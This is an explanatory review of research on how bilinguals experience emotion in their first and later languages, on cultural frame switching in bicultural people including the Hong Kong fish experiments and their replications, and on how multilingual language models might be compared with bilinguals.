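# Bilingual emotion, cultural frame switching and multilingual language models

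## Bilinguals, language models and the comparison between them

People who speak more than one language often report that emotional words affect them differently in each. Psychologists and linguists have studied such reports for more than half a century, using questionnaires, recordings of sweating and pupil size, and moral dilemmas posed in a person's first language or a foreign one. More recently, researchers have put similar questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can converse in dozens of languages. A model that described grief one way in English and another way in Japanese would look rather like a bilingual person with separate emotional habits for each language. How close the likeness is depends on which human findings are used for the comparison, since they concern different things and some are disputed.

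### Who counts as bilingual, and who as bicultural

Researchers have mostly stopped reserving the word "bilingual" for people with perfect command of two languages, although everyday usage still tends to. *Inside the kaleidoscope* (2024), a perspective article on people who feel different in each of their languages, traces the demand for equal mastery to an older tradition and describes bilingualism as the use of languages for different purposes and with different degrees of skill. The psycholinguist François Grosjean uses the word for people who live with two or more languages, and estimates that they make up at least half the world's population.

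A person's L1 is their first language, learned in early childhood; a child who grows up with two languages from birth has two L1s. An LX is any language learned later, whether it is the person's second or fifth. Dewaele (2018), in *Why the dichotomy ‘L1 versus LX user’ is better*, recommends "L1 user" and "LX user" over "native" and "non-native speaker", arguing that the older terms rank one group above the other. Many studies use "L2" instead of "LX". Late bilinguals are people who learned their LX after early childhood, often at school or after migrating. These labels refer to the order of learning, not current skill. For example, Caldwell-Harris (2014), in *Emotionality differences between a native and foreign language*, describes Americans who learned Spanish first, from their parents, and then English from school and friends, and for whom Spanish was no longer the stronger language.

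Being bicultural is separate from being bilingual. Grosjean's chapter *Bilinguals Who Are Also Bicultural* (2024) describes bicultural people as those who take part in the life of two or more cultures, adapt their attitudes and behaviour to those cultures at least in part, and blend elements of them. Knowing a language does not guarantee any of this. A Dutch engineer who reads and writes English all day but has never lived among English speakers is bilingual but has only one culture. An Irish nurse who settles in Australia may become bicultural without learning a new language.

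The difference matters because of cultural frame switching, a shift in a bicultural person's thinking, feeling or behaviour towards one culture's pattern when some cue of that culture is present. Language can be such a cue, but Purpuri and colleagues, in *Bicultural bilinguals*, cite a study of bilingual Hispanic-American women in which a change of language triggered the shift only in those who were bicultural. One study is weak support for a general rule, but if vocabulary and grammar alone caused the shift, the other women should have shifted too. Purpuri and colleagues think it more likely that a change of language changes the mental context, bringing back memories and expectations from the places where the person used that language, and that these cause the shift.

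### Four meanings of "emotion in a language"

The best-known reports concern emotional resonance, or how strongly words in a language strike the person who hears or says them. Toivo, Scheepers and Dewaele (2023), in *RER-LX*, retell the case of Barbara, a German woman living in Britain with an English-speaking husband, who considered herself equally proficient in both languages. She got involved when she told her children off in German, but in English it was "a purely rational disciplinary thing". Her experience fits a broad pattern in a questionnaire on bilingualism and emotions answered by 1,579 adult multilinguals. Emotion words had more resonance in their first language than in one learned later, even among people who rated themselves equally proficient in both. Researchers also look for physical signs of resonance, such as whether the pupils widen more at a charged word than at a neutral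 one.

Languages also differ in their emotion concepts. Japanese has *amae*, roughly the wish to have someone take care of you, which has no ready English equivalent. *Understanding Love in the L1 and the Additional Language* treats fear and anger as universal, but treats the content of love, shame and guilt as varying with culture and personal experience. Two words that a dictionary pairs as translations can therefore mean somewhat different things to the people who use them, without either word necessarily feeling stronger.

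Display rules are norms about who may show which emotion to whom. *Emotion Understanding in Bilingual Preschoolers* points out that a child who acquires two languages in two cultural settings has to learn two sets of these rules. The review *The Bilingual Heart* reports that some researchers attribute bilinguals' differences in expressing and perceiving emotion to display rules, while others point to age of learning, proficiency and frequency of use. Bilinguals can also express emotion more freely in the language in which they feel it less strongly. Among 204 Persian-English immigrants in Canada whom Toivo and colleagues discuss, women reported swearing less than men in Persian but not in English. One woman said she could not swear in Persian because she felt the heaviness of the words, which suggests that she swore often in English because the words felt weaker to her.

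Emotion may influence judgment, and so may the language in which a problem is presented. Caldwell-Harris cites work by two research teams in which bilinguals made slightly more rational decisions about short scenarios written in a foreign language. A change in choice or judgment when a problem is presented in an LX is called the foreign language effect. Weaker feeling is one possible explanation, but a changed choice does not measure feeling, and people may choose differently in a foreign language for reasons that have little to do with emotion.

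When people make the common remark "I feel like a different person in Italian", it is unclear which of these they mean. *Inside the kaleidoscope* describes an analysis by Dewaele of 1,005 people in which the strength of this experience was unrelated to the age at which they learned their second language or to their self-rated proficiency in it. Both are among the factors that researchers most often connect with weaker resonance. Feeling like a different person in a language therefore probably has at least partly different causes, and cannot be used to measure how strongly someone feels its words.

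### Why a second language might bring a second repertoire

One influential theory gives a reason to expect more than a difference in strength. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015), in *The role of language in emotion*, argue that people construct emotions from ingredients that are not specific to emotion. The more familiar view is that fear and anger are inborn states with their own machinery in the brain, and that words merely describe them afterwards. In their account, a pounding heart before a speech becomes fear or excitement when the brain interprets it using what the person knows about those emotions from remembered episodes and from other people. Episodes of a single emotion vary a great deal (people shout in anger, cry in anger, or go still), and Lindquist and colleagues propose that the word holds the category together, as a kind of "glue". Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist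 Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, set out a later version, the theory of constructed emotion. In this version, the brain continually reassembles past events that resemble the present one and uses them to predict what to do and what the coming sensations mean, rather than waiting for a bodily feeling and then classifying it.

If emotion concepts consist of past episodes grouped under words, then a person who learns a language by living among its speakers groups new episodes under new words. That person may develop a second emotion repertoire, tending to name, report or express different emotions, or the same emotions on different occasions. A pupil who learns from a vocabulary list that German *Wut* means anger only attaches a new label to an old concept. The theory therefore gives much more reason to expect a second repertoire in biculturals than in classroom learners.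 Some of the evidence that words play this role is suggestive. In one experiment, people who saw labels for fear before listening to unpleasant music became more averse to risk than people who saw labels for anger or no labels. In another, Herero speakers from the Himba people of Namibia agreed with one another in sorting photographs of faces, but their piles cut across the English categories of anger, disgust, fear and sadness. That experiment compared two populations, so it doesn't show whether one person can have both ways of sorting and switch between them with the language. The theory also remains contested. Barrett and Lida describe their field as a stalemate after about 150 years of work, and *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, a reply to an attempt at reconciliation, calls the theory and its rival, basic emotion theory, "intrinsically irreconcilable".

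### How a multilingual model comes about

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, a computer shows it enormous amounts of text, mostly by human authors, and adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* why emotion enters at this stage. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that keeps track of a writer's emotional state will predict the next words better. The text comes in many languages, but in very unequal amounts, usually with far more English than anything else. The model uses the same numbers for all of them, and the basic design doesn't set aside separate numbers for each language. If a model has different emotional habits in Korean and in English, it must have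 learned them from the text.

Developers then shape the model's behaviour as an assistant, in a stage called post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's novel. Developers want the character to be helpful, honest and harmless, but they cannot specify its response to every situation. Where their guidance runs out, the model relies on what it learned about people during pretraining. Post-training complicates the comparison with bilinguals because a single character, with a manner its developers chose, now answers in every language and may reduce differences that the pretraining text would have produced.

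Experimenters can vary the language in which they question a multilingual model (the prompt language) and can also give it a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a native speaker of Korean. A persona prompt can be written in any language, so they can ask in English for a Korean speaker's answer, or ask in Korean without saying who is answering. A Korean-English bilingual's languages, by contrast, are already tied to that person's life history. Experimenters with access to the model itself can also record its internal activity, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer, and look for patterns that correspond to emotion concepts (emotion vectors).

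Just as bilingual people are not always bicultural, language models can handle a language well and still do badly on the culture of its speakers. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at ByteDance and elsewhere, found this when it tested 21 leading models on 1,064 factual questions written by native sources in 11 language groups. The pattern was consistent with uneven training text, and the models stayed confident even when they did badly. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) examined values by comparing the answers of Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's models with the spread of human answers in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. As the models became more capable, their answers in Portuguese moved closer to the human ones, but in some other languages there was no steady trend. Neither study measured emotion, but both give reason not to assume that a model which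 writes good Korean will also report emotions as Koreans do.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and that arise from internal representations of emotion concepts. They add that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience. In what follows, a model's "emotional response" means something in its output or internal activity that an experimenter can measure without deciding whether the model feels anything.

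### Three claims in the comparison

To call a model a kind of bilingual is to run together at least three claims. They can succeed or fail separately.

One claim is that a model has weaker emotional responses in some languages than in others. A model has no childhood, so the nearest thing it has to an L1 is the language that supplied most of its training text. If the claim is true, its responses should be weaker in other languages. Given the same news of a death in English and in Swahili, a model trained mostly on English should rate it as less upsetting in Swahili, or its internal activity should separate the sad message less sharply from a neutral one. The test needs to check comprehension, because a model that misreads the Swahili sentence will also respond weakly. Barbara understood her English perfectly well, and the relevant human finding is that resonance differs even when skill does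 not. The fair comparison is therefore between languages in which the model has been shown to understand the material. Equal responses in those languages would count against the claim.

Another claim is that a model's emotion repertoire changes with the prompt language. The overall strength of emotion may stay the same while the emotions differ, so the same insult from a colleague might bring out anger in one language and shame in another. Because models are sensitive to wording, the difference between languages should at least be larger than the difference between two wordings of the prompt in a single language. To resemble a bicultural person, the model must also shift towards the answers that people from the relevant culture give, and it should do so when only the language changes. If an English prompt to act as a Korean speaker shifts the answers but a switch to Korean without a persona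 does not, then the model can portray a Korean speaker on request, but the language itself does not change its repertoire.

The remaining claim, that a model's judgments change with the language as a bilingual's do, requires more than showing that they change. Studies of the foreign language effect have often used sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several, and they report that people are more willing to accept the harm in an LX. A model that resembles a bilingual should therefore accept the harm more often in its weaker languages. If reduced emotion is the cause, the shift should also be largest where the model's emotional responses are weakest. A model that was readier to sacrifice the one person in Chinese than in English might only be reflecting how Chinese and English writers discuss such cases. The human effect is supposed to depend on the language being foreign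 to the person, so English should produce it in a Spaniard and Spanish in an American. A model trained mostly on Chinese text should then show the opposite pattern from one trained mostly on English text.

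## Taboo words and childhood reprimands in a first and a later language

Someone who says that swearing comes more easily in English may be describing a real difference in feeling or only repeating a common belief about foreign languages. In 2003 the psychologists Catherine Harris, Ayşe Ayçiçeği and Jean Berko Gleason published an experiment in which they looked for such a difference by measuring sweat. Their participants were 32 Turkish speakers who had started to learn English after the age of 12 and had lived in the United States for an average of four years. The participants rated words and phrases in both languages for pleasantness while electrodes on their fingertips recorded how well their skin conducted electricity.

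Pavlenko (2012), in *Affective processing in bilingual speakers*, explains that a threatening or personally relevant stimulus raises adrenaline in the blood, the person sweats slightly, and damp skin conducts electricity better. Skin conductance rises 1 to 1.5 seconds after the stimulus, so researchers can match the rise to a single word. People have no direct control over it, which makes it a useful check on what they say about themselves. But it measures only arousal, so a threat, a declaration of love and a difficult task can all raise it.

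### The Turkish experiment and its repeat

Harris and her colleagues used neutral words, positive words such as "bride" and "joy", negative words such as "cancer" and "death", taboo words, and childhood reprimands such as "Shame on you!" They presented the material both in print and as speech. Taboo words and reprimands drew stronger skin responses in Turkish than in English, and the difference was clearer when people heard the words than when they read them. *Psychophysiological Studies of Emotional Arousal to Bilingual Speakers' First and Second Languages* (Harris, 2003) adds that taboo words had the largest effect overall, but that the gap between the languages was widest for reprimands. The English reprimand "Go to your room" caused little arousal. Several participants said afterwards that they had imagined hearing Turkish relatives scold them.

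The reprimands are the most informative part of this result. Their words are mild, and an adult with reasonable English knows what "Go to your room" means, but someone who learned English as a teenager or later did not grow up hearing it from an angry parent. Taboo words are harder to interpret, because a newcomer can learn their force at any age from friends, films or an embarrassing mistake.

The participants may have reacted more strongly to Turkish because they were surprised to hear it in an American laboratory, or because they were homesick. Ayçiçeği-Dinn and Harris (who by then published as Caldwell-Harris) therefore repeated the experiment in Turkey, with university students who had learned English as a foreign language, and reported the results in *Emotion and lying in a non-native language* (2009). Pavlenko reports that 70 students took part and that the researchers dropped the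 taboo words so that the milder phrases would draw larger responses. Turkish phrases again produced the stronger reactions, especially the reprimands.

In a second experiment in the same paper, 45 students read true and false statements aloud in both languages, some about religious belief or family and others about trivial matters such as a favourite drink. Lies raised skin conductance more than true statements did. English raised it more than Turkish in every condition, the reverse of the first experiment's result, yet the students rated their Turkish lies as more strongly felt. Reading aloud in a weaker language is nerve-racking, and skin conductance can't be used to distinguish that anxiety from guilt. This is a serious limitation of the method, but it doesn't undermine the result for reprimands. If the strain of using English raises skin conductance, it should have strengthened the responses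 to English reprimands, yet they were still weaker than the responses to Turkish ones.

### Speakers who learned English earlier

In a 2004 study, which Pavlenko summarises, Harris compared two groups of Spanish-English bilinguals in the United States. The 15 people in the early group had begun learning English at an average age of 3.7 and spoke it better than Spanish. The 21 in the later group had begun at 7.9 on average, but had moved to the country between the ages of 13 and 25 and were still stronger in Spanish. The early group responded about equally in the two languages. In the later group, Spanish reprimands had more effect than English ones, though the gap was smaller than among the Turkish speakers.

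In both groups, however, taboo words in English produced the strongest responses. Pavlenko takes this as a sign that a first language stops being the more emotional one when another becomes dominant. This could explain the result in the group that had become stronger in English, but not in the group that was still stronger in Spanish. She also raises the possibility that taboo words are more acceptable among Spanish speakers and reprimands less severe among English speakers. In that case, the result would depend on how each culture uses these phrases. Either way, the finding rules out the simple claim that every emotional word produces a stronger response in the first language.

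People's own accounts also sometimes differed from their skin responses. When Harris interviewed 31 Spanish-English and 35 Mandarin-English speakers, every native speaker of Spanish said that Spanish felt more emotional. The Mandarin speakers disagreed, and some described English as a language of emotional freedom. A few insisted that English was their more emotional language, although their skin responded equally to both languages or more to Mandarin. Either the skin measure failed to detect something these people felt, or by "emotional" they meant how freely they could speak in English.

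### Pupils, faces and brain activity

Pupil size is a second bodily measure. Toivo and Scheepers (2019), in *Pupillary responses to affective words in bilinguals’ first versus second language*, used it to address what they saw as a weakness in the skin studies, where emotional and neutral phrases might also have differed in length, frequency or abstractness. They picked 30 highly arousing words and 30 calm ones in each of three languages ("riot" and "swamp" are English examples), matched them on these properties as closely as they could, and corrected for the remaining differences in the analysis. They avoided using translations of the same words because the bilinguals took the test in both of their languages.

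The participants were students in Glasgow: 32 Finnish speakers, 32 German speakers and 32 people who spoke only English. Each word appeared for a quarter of a second or less before a row of Xs replaced it, and the participant then pressed a button to say whether they had recognised it. They recognised about 98 percent of the words. In all three groups, pupils widened more for arousing words than for calm ones when the words were in the participants' first language. When the Finnish and German speakers read English words, no such difference was detectable. This was true of both groups, even though German is closely related to English and Finnish is not.

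The statistical evidence is modest. If language had no influence on the bilinguals' pupils, chance would produce a difference this large between their two languages about 4 times in 100. The comparison with the English speakers was weaker still, at almost 5 in 100. The bilinguals' pupils were about as wide for arousing words in English as in their own language, but calm words drew wider pupils in English than in Finnish or German. Pupils also widen with mental effort, so the gap between calm words such as "swamp" and arousing words such as "riot" may have narrowed in English partly because ordinary words took more work to process. Toivo and Scheepers acknowledge this and say that a proper neutral baseline would be needed to settle it.

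In an earlier pupil study, *What do your eyes reveal about your foreign language?*, Iacozza, Costa and Duñabeitia (2017) had native Spanish speakers read sentences aloud in Spanish or English. According to Toivo and Scheepers, some sentences contained phrases like "hostile terrorist", while others had something like "civil receptionist" in the same position. The alarming sentences widened the readers' pupils more than the others did, but this difference was smaller in English. The readers also rated each sentence's emotional impact on a seven-point scale, and the language made no difference to their ratings. They evidently knew how upsetting the English sentences were, even though their pupils reacted less.

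Toivo (2020), in *Reduced emotional resonance in bilinguals’ L2*, describes a 2017 experiment in which Baumeister, Foroni and colleagues tested memory and recorded skin conductance and the small facial muscle movements that emotional language can trigger. People usually remember emotional material better than neutral material, and this benefit was larger in the first language. There was only partial evidence that facial muscles responded less in the later language.

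Hsu, Jacobs and Conrad scanned people's brains while they read passages of Harry Potter, in a study that Toivo and colleagues review. Happy passages produced more activity than neutral ones in the amygdala, a structure closely involved in emotion, and in part of the left frontal cortex, but only when people read in their first language. Reading passages from a novel is much closer to ordinary reading than seeing single words flashed on a screen, so the study addresses a common complaint about the field.

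EEG recordings suggest that emotional responses in an LX may be delayed rather than weaker. Opitz and Degner tested 16 German-French and 16 French-German bilinguals and found that an early brain response to emotional words was about as large in the second language as in the first, but came later. Toivo and Scheepers considered whether a delay could explain their own result. Pupil size peaked at about the same time in every condition, which is evidence against a delay. But for the German speakers reading English, the curves for arousing and calm words were starting to separate just as the recording ended, so Toivo and Scheepers could not rule out a delay.

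### Tasks in which the difference shrinks or disappears

Results are much less consistent when psychologists measure speed, accuracy or memory instead of bodily responses. A common method is the emotional Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink. Upsetting words distract them and slow their answers, so LX words should slow them less if those words have less emotional force. Eilola and Havelka (2011), in *Behavioural and physiological responses to the emotional and taboo Stroop tasks*, gave the task in English to native speakers and to Greek speakers who had started English at about eight. Negative and taboo words slowed both groups in the same pattern. But the researchers also recorded skin conductance during the task, and Pavlenko reports that these words raised it only in the native speakers.

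Memory experiments have produced conflicting results. Pavlenko lists one in which bilinguals remembered emotional words better than neutral ones only in their first language, another in which Turkish speakers remembered English taboo words and reprimands especially well, and a third, with 168 bilinguals, in which the language made no difference. People may remember an English reprimand because it is novel or they had to think harder about it. In *The effects of language and emotionality of stimuli on vocabulary learning*, emotional contexts improved people's accuracy at matching new names by 5 percent in one experiment and 7 percent in another, but the improvement was no smaller in a foreign language. This null result is more informative than most because the task did detect an effect of emotion.

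Results can depend on the measure used, even within a single experiment. *Using Mouse Tracking to Investigate Auditory Taboo Effects* tracked people's mouse movements while they judged whether what they heard was a real English word. Taboo words influenced LX speakers less when measured by number of errors and mouse paths, but not when measured by reaction times. In a large 2015 study that Toivo discusses, Ponari and colleagues found that emotional words affected reaction times in the same way for native English speakers and for people with a wide range of other first languages.

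Toivo suspects that many of these tasks cannot detect reduced resonance. She also blames careless choice of test words. Studies often use translated pairs, so bilinguals see each meaning twice, and often ignore word length and frequency, which affect reading speed. These criticisms are fair, but they also apply to some of the positive findings, including the early skin studies. Dismissing a task as insensitive whenever it fails to show the expected difference would also be too convenient. Eilola and Havelka's experiment is a better defence, because the two kinds of measure disagreed in the same people at the same time.

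Even ratings of the words can mislead, because they reflect what people have learned about a word, and people can know that a word is dangerous to use without reacting to it emotionally. Toivo and colleagues describe a survey by Dewaele in which 1,159 native and 1,165 non-native users of English judged 30 insults and other negative words. The non-native users overestimated the offensiveness of 29 of the 30, perhaps because teachers had warned them against using such words. They underestimated only the most offensive word on the list. If LX words simply felt weaker, the non-native users should have found the other words less offensive too.

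### "Disembodied" words

Pavlenko's explanation of the mixed results starts from that distinction. She separates recognising that an emotional word's meaning is pleasant or unpleasant from having a bodily reaction to it. A native speaker does both automatically. Someone who learned the language late but speaks it well may recognise the meaning nearly as fast but have hardly any bodily reaction, which would produce the results Eilola and Havelka saw. In her phrase, late learners may process the later language "semantically but not affectively".

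Pavlenko traces this to the way children learn to talk. A small child hears words together with faces, smells, touch and gut sensations, while memory and emotional regulation are still developing. Some words become tied to comfort, and others become tied to punishment through the same kind of conditioning that makes a dog cower at a raised newspaper. Classrooms offer few such experiences apart from the fear of making mistakes, so pupils learn what Pavlenko calls disembodied words, which they can understand and use but which lack these emotional associations.

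The review uses "L1 advantage" to mean quicker, more automatic processing of emotion in the first language, together with stronger skin responses. In a later language, emotional words interfere less with other tasks, which the review calls an "L2 advantage". Colbeck and Bowers found a clear L2 advantage when they flashed a rapid stream of words at 19 native English speakers and 20 Chinese speakers of English, who had to report the colour word and ignore the rest. When a taboo word came shortly before the colour word, the native speakers got the colour wrong 13.9 percent of the time and the Chinese speakers 5.6 percent. Some of the Chinese speakers might not have known the taboo words, but the gap remained, at 13.0 against 6.7 percent, among people who could define them all.

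Both labels describe a gap between two languages, which could mean that the response to the L1 is unusually strong or that the response to the LX is unusually weak. Comparing a bilingual's languages cannot show which is true. In Toivo and Scheepers' study, the English words that had no detectable effect on the Finns and Germans did affect the group of English speakers, while the Finns and Germans reacted normally to their own languages. That looks more like a weak response to the LX. Pavlenko would caution that a bilingual's L1 is not quite the same as a monolingual's only language, because learning a second language can change how people use their first.

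"Disembodied" is probably too strong a word for what the experiments show. The students in Turkey sweated more when they read statements aloud in English than in Turkish, so a foreign language can affect the body, if only through anxiety. Toivo cites work in which words associated with a location, such as "star", primed upward or downward movements as much in a second language as in a first. She sees no consensus in the wider literature, and one review she cites concludes that later languages are at least partly embodied. Pavlenko herself limits the claim of disembodiment to some bilinguals, mainly late learners and people who know the language only from lessons. She also points out that the most reliable results come from taboo words and reprimands, which are a small and unusual part of any vocabulary.

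### Why a later language might feel weaker

The largest source on who experiences the difference is an online questionnaire that Dewaele and Pavlenko ran from 2001 to 2003, completed by 1,579 multilinguals with 75 first languages between them. On average, respondents rated each successive language they had learned as less emotional than the one before. A later language felt stronger to people who had learned it early or at least partly outside the classroom, and how well they spoke it and how often they used it also mattered. The sample was far from typical, since 71 percent of respondents were women, 79 percent worked or studied in fields connected with language, and all had chosen to fill in a long form in English about their feelings.

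The effects of age of acquisition, proficiency and frequency of use are hard to separate. Caldwell-Harris notes that people who start a language early usually become proficient, that proficient people use the language more, and that use makes them more proficient. Each explanation therefore has to be judged on the unusual cases where these factors don't occur together, such as an early start without proficiency.

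One explanation is the age at which a person learned the language. The brain systems for emotion mature in childhood, and words learned then might become more deeply connected to them. Pavlenko offers a speculative evolutionary version. Our ancestors lived in small groups, and adults may have gained little from being able to bond emotionally with a new language, just as most adults never lose their accent. The early bilinguals in Harris's studies partly fit this account, because English learned in early childhood moved them as much as Spanish. But they had Spanish from birth and English only later, so if age alone determined the response, Spanish should have moved them more. Caldwell-Harris concludes that a language may have to be both learned early and well mastered to have a stronger emotional effect, though she says this needs more evidence.

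The age at which people start learning the LX seems to matter even less. Toivo and Scheepers' students had started English at school, at eight or nine on average, and moved to an English-speaking country only later. They still showed the reduced response. In much of the research, people who learned the LX early had also arrived early in a country where it was spoken, so what looks like an effect of age could just as well be an effect of surroundings.

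Proficiency, the most obvious alternative, also fails to explain the results on its own. The early Spanish-English bilinguals spoke English better than Spanish, so English should have had the stronger effect on them, but it did not. Toivo and colleagues provide another reason to distinguish proficiency from reduced emotional resonance. Using surveys of 688 and 247 people, they developed a 15-question scale of reduced resonance whose items agree well with one another (the usual index of reliability, which runs up to 1, should lie between 0.8 and 0.9). Scores on this scale are more distinct from scores on a standard English test than scores from older questionnaire items were. Proficiency still can't be ruled out, because Toivo and Scheepers relied on students' own ratings of their English, and recognising a word on a screen requires little proficiency.

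Toivo and colleagues also describe a survey in which Dewaele and his co-workers asked 271 British people, 282 Greeks and 271 Hungarians how emotional they became when watching news and films in English, how often they laughed and how far they trusted what they heard. The British reacted most, and the Greeks reacted more than the Hungarians despite equal skill in English. Greek television subtitles foreign films while Hungarian television dubs them, so the Greeks had probably spent years hearing people cry, joke and shout in English. The researchers also mention differences in teaching, and a comparison of two countries can't separate the effects of teaching and television.

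Those years of subtitled films could have worked through exposure alone or through the emotion in them. The best evidence for exposure is an experiment by Degner, Doycheva and Wentura that used priming, in which people respond faster to a word if the one before it was similarly pleasant or unpleasant. German-French and French-German bilinguals all showed this effect in their first language. In their second language, whether French or German, it appeared only in those who used that language often in everyday life. Pavlenko objects that priming measures how automatically people recognise a word's pleasantness, and that nobody had yet shown that frequent use also brings back the bodily reaction.

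Caldwell-Harris favours the view that a word gains its force from the emotional situations in which a person learns and uses it, rather than from how often they use it. She concedes that the two explanations rarely differ in practice, because people who use a language a lot generally end up quarrelling and falling in love in it. They lead to different predictions only for someone who uses a later language (LX) constantly but without much feeling, such as a Dutch engineer who works in English all day. She expects English words to still have little emotional force for such people, but no experiment in her article tests them.

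In a study that Pavlenko reviews, Russian speakers in the United States who had arrived after the age of 10 reported feeling both positive and negative emotion more strongly in Russian. Those who had arrived earlier reported feeling negative emotion more strongly in Russian and positive emotion more strongly in English. Stronger negative emotion was associated with using a language in the family, and stronger positive emotion with using it among friends. People's experiences in each language explain the early arrivals' split, whereas age and proficiency do not. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had just 23 early and 21 late arrivals and relied on self-reports.

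In Ponari's large reaction-time study, age of learning, frequency of use and immersion all failed to predict how people responded to emotional English words. Toivo suspects that reaction times miss the bodily part of the response. If so, we can learn little from this result about what causes that part. Either way, the remaining evidence for each factor comes from small laboratory samples and questionnaires.

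Display rules could explain some of people's behaviour without any change in what they feel. But Harris's Mandarin speakers reacted more to emotional phrases if they reported that, in childhood and as adults, it had been acceptable to express emotion and use taboo words. Here the norm seems to have affected bodily responses as well as behaviour. A child who seldom hears endearments is unlikely to form strong associations with them, so display rules may work partly by shaping the emotional context in which a language is learned. In a later study of 64 Mandarin-English speakers, some reacted more strongly to endearments in English than in Mandarin. The researchers gave this result little weight because they had asked participants to recall a situation for each phrase, and doing so in a weaker language may itself take effort.

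*Embarrassment guides language choice* found that 1,083 bilinguals from China, the United States, Canada, Mexico and Spain preferred a foreign language for embarrassing topics and expected less serious emotional consequences when using one. Their preference was predicted by whether the language was native to them, not by the culture it belonged to. If display rules were the whole explanation, people would speak more freely in the language of the more permissive culture, so English would be easier for a Chinese speaker to be frank in, but Chinese would not be easier for an American. The study is good evidence that foreignness itself matters, although it covers only which language people would choose and what they expect to feel, which may differ from what they do feel.

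Pavlenko suggests a more decisive test, using people who have lived so long in a later language that their first has begun to fade. If the emotional difference comes from childhood maturation, they should still react more to the L1. If it comes from frequency, the later language should have caught up or moved ahead. If it comes from emotional context, the later language should have caught up or moved ahead mainly in people with close relationships in that language, especially those raising children in it, since parenthood is the closest an adult comes to reliving childhood. Children adopted abroad could provide a similar test. Eight adults whom French families had adopted from Korea between the ages of three and eight could no longer tell Korean from Japanese, and their brains showed no special response to Korean, but that study did not look at emotion. When Pavlenko wrote, no one had run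 the test on either group. For Barbara, the German mother in Britain, raising children in a later language had not closed the gap.

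## Do bicultural people's emotions change with the language they use?

Besides feeling emotions less strongly in a language they learned later, bicultural people might also feel different emotions in each language. For example, the same remark from a colleague might make someone angry in English and ashamed in Korean. Much of the research on this possibility developed from an experiment about fish that did not measure emotion.

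### The fish experiment

In 1997 the psychologist Ying-yi Hong and her colleagues published an experiment with students in Hong Kong, where Chinese and Western culture had mixed during more than 150 years of British rule. Some students saw eight pictures of American icons, such as Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty. Others saw eight Chinese icons, such as the Great Wall and a dragon, and a comparison group saw natural scenes such as clouds. All the students then looked at a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group and rated, on a 12-point scale, whether the others were chasing it (low) or it was leading them (high). *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?* (Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, 2025) gives the average ratings as 7.22 after American pictures, 6.74 after natural scenes and 6.28 after Chinese pictures.

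Earlier research had found that Americans tend to explain behaviour by something inside the individual, and Chinese people by pressure from outside. The students had therefore moved towards the habit of whichever culture they had just seen in pictures. The gap was wider when Hong's team asked the students to explain in their own words. After American pictures, 84 percent of the usable explanations referred to something about the fish itself, compared with 52 percent after Chinese pictures. The method appealed to cultural psychologists because Americans and Chinese people differ in much besides culture, including their political systems and institutions, whereas in Hong Kong a researcher could assign the cultural cue at random and keep everything else the same.

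The standard explanation is knowledge activation. Someone who grows up with two cultures stores two sets of assumptions about why people act as they do. A picture of the Great Wall brings one set to mind, making the person more likely to apply it to anything ambiguous. This requires existing knowledge, so the pictures should not affect someone who has had little contact with the other culture. The knowledge also has to suit the task. In a later experiment, Hong's team found the effect only when the leading fish had a different colour from the rest, which made the contrast between individual and group obvious. People who notice or dislike a cue may also react against it and shift the other way.

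For emotion, a person interprets the colleague's remark instead of the fish, and the cue is the language instead of the pictures. Someone with two sets of assumptions might take the remark as an insult or as a deserved correction.

### Replications that disagree

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales repeated the fish experiment six times with 2,671 people in Hong Kong. They preregistered every attempt, recording their predictions and planned analyses beforehand. The first attempt used the original pictures and 369 university students. The averages were 8.83 after American pictures and 8.66 after Chinese ones, a gap of 0.17, compared with the 0.94 that Hong's team had found. In their own explanations, the students mentioned the fish's inner qualities most often after the Chinese pictures, the opposite of the prediction.

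In the other five experiments they tried to remove possible reasons for the failure. They used newer pictures that a later team had designed, and recruited people aged 30 or over, who might have kept a bicultural outlook from the 1990s. From the fourth experiment on, they gave the leading fish its own colour. They ran the fifth entirely in English and the sixth entirely in Chinese, in case the language of the questions had been cancelling out the pictures. None of this produced the expected shift, and in the second experiment people moved significantly in the wrong direction. Each experiment had a 70 to 90 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. Together they yielded a difference of 0.035 standard deviations in the wrong direction, compared with 0.38 in the right direction in 1997. (The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their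 average.)

*New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect. After seeing American or Chinese pictures, 107 students in Hong Kong rated explanations of two fish cartoons on a five-point scale. Explanations that attributed the fish's behaviour to the fish itself scored an average of 3.24 after American pictures and 2.70 after Chinese ones, a difference of 1.48 standard deviations. Among 272 students in mainland China, the difference was 1.06 standard deviations. There was no reliable effect among 258 mainland adults aged 43 to 70, who had spent their early years in a China that was largely closed to the West.

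Including older adults was useful because nobody had checked whether the pictures affect people who are not bicultural. If American icons shifted people's thinking merely by being brighter or busier, they should have shifted this group's thinking too. But Wang and colleagues concede that older people may be less sensitive to such cues. The older group also had less education than the students. Its estimated effect was 0.27 standard deviations, with a margin of error wide enough to include a moderate effect.

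The two teams' designs differ in ways that could matter. Wang and colleagues did not preregister their studies, and only about 35 people in Hong Kong saw each set of pictures. Their participants rated how much they liked each American or Chinese picture and said which country it stood for, while Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales had participants write about the culture or the pictures. Both tasks make the theme obvious, so a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain why only one team found an effect. Wang and colleagues also averaged ten ratings, while the other team used a single scale. Averaging ten ratings reduces random variation, so the same shift looks larger in standard deviations. That might explain part of the 1.48, but using a single scale wouldn't make an effect disappear in samples as large as Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales's.

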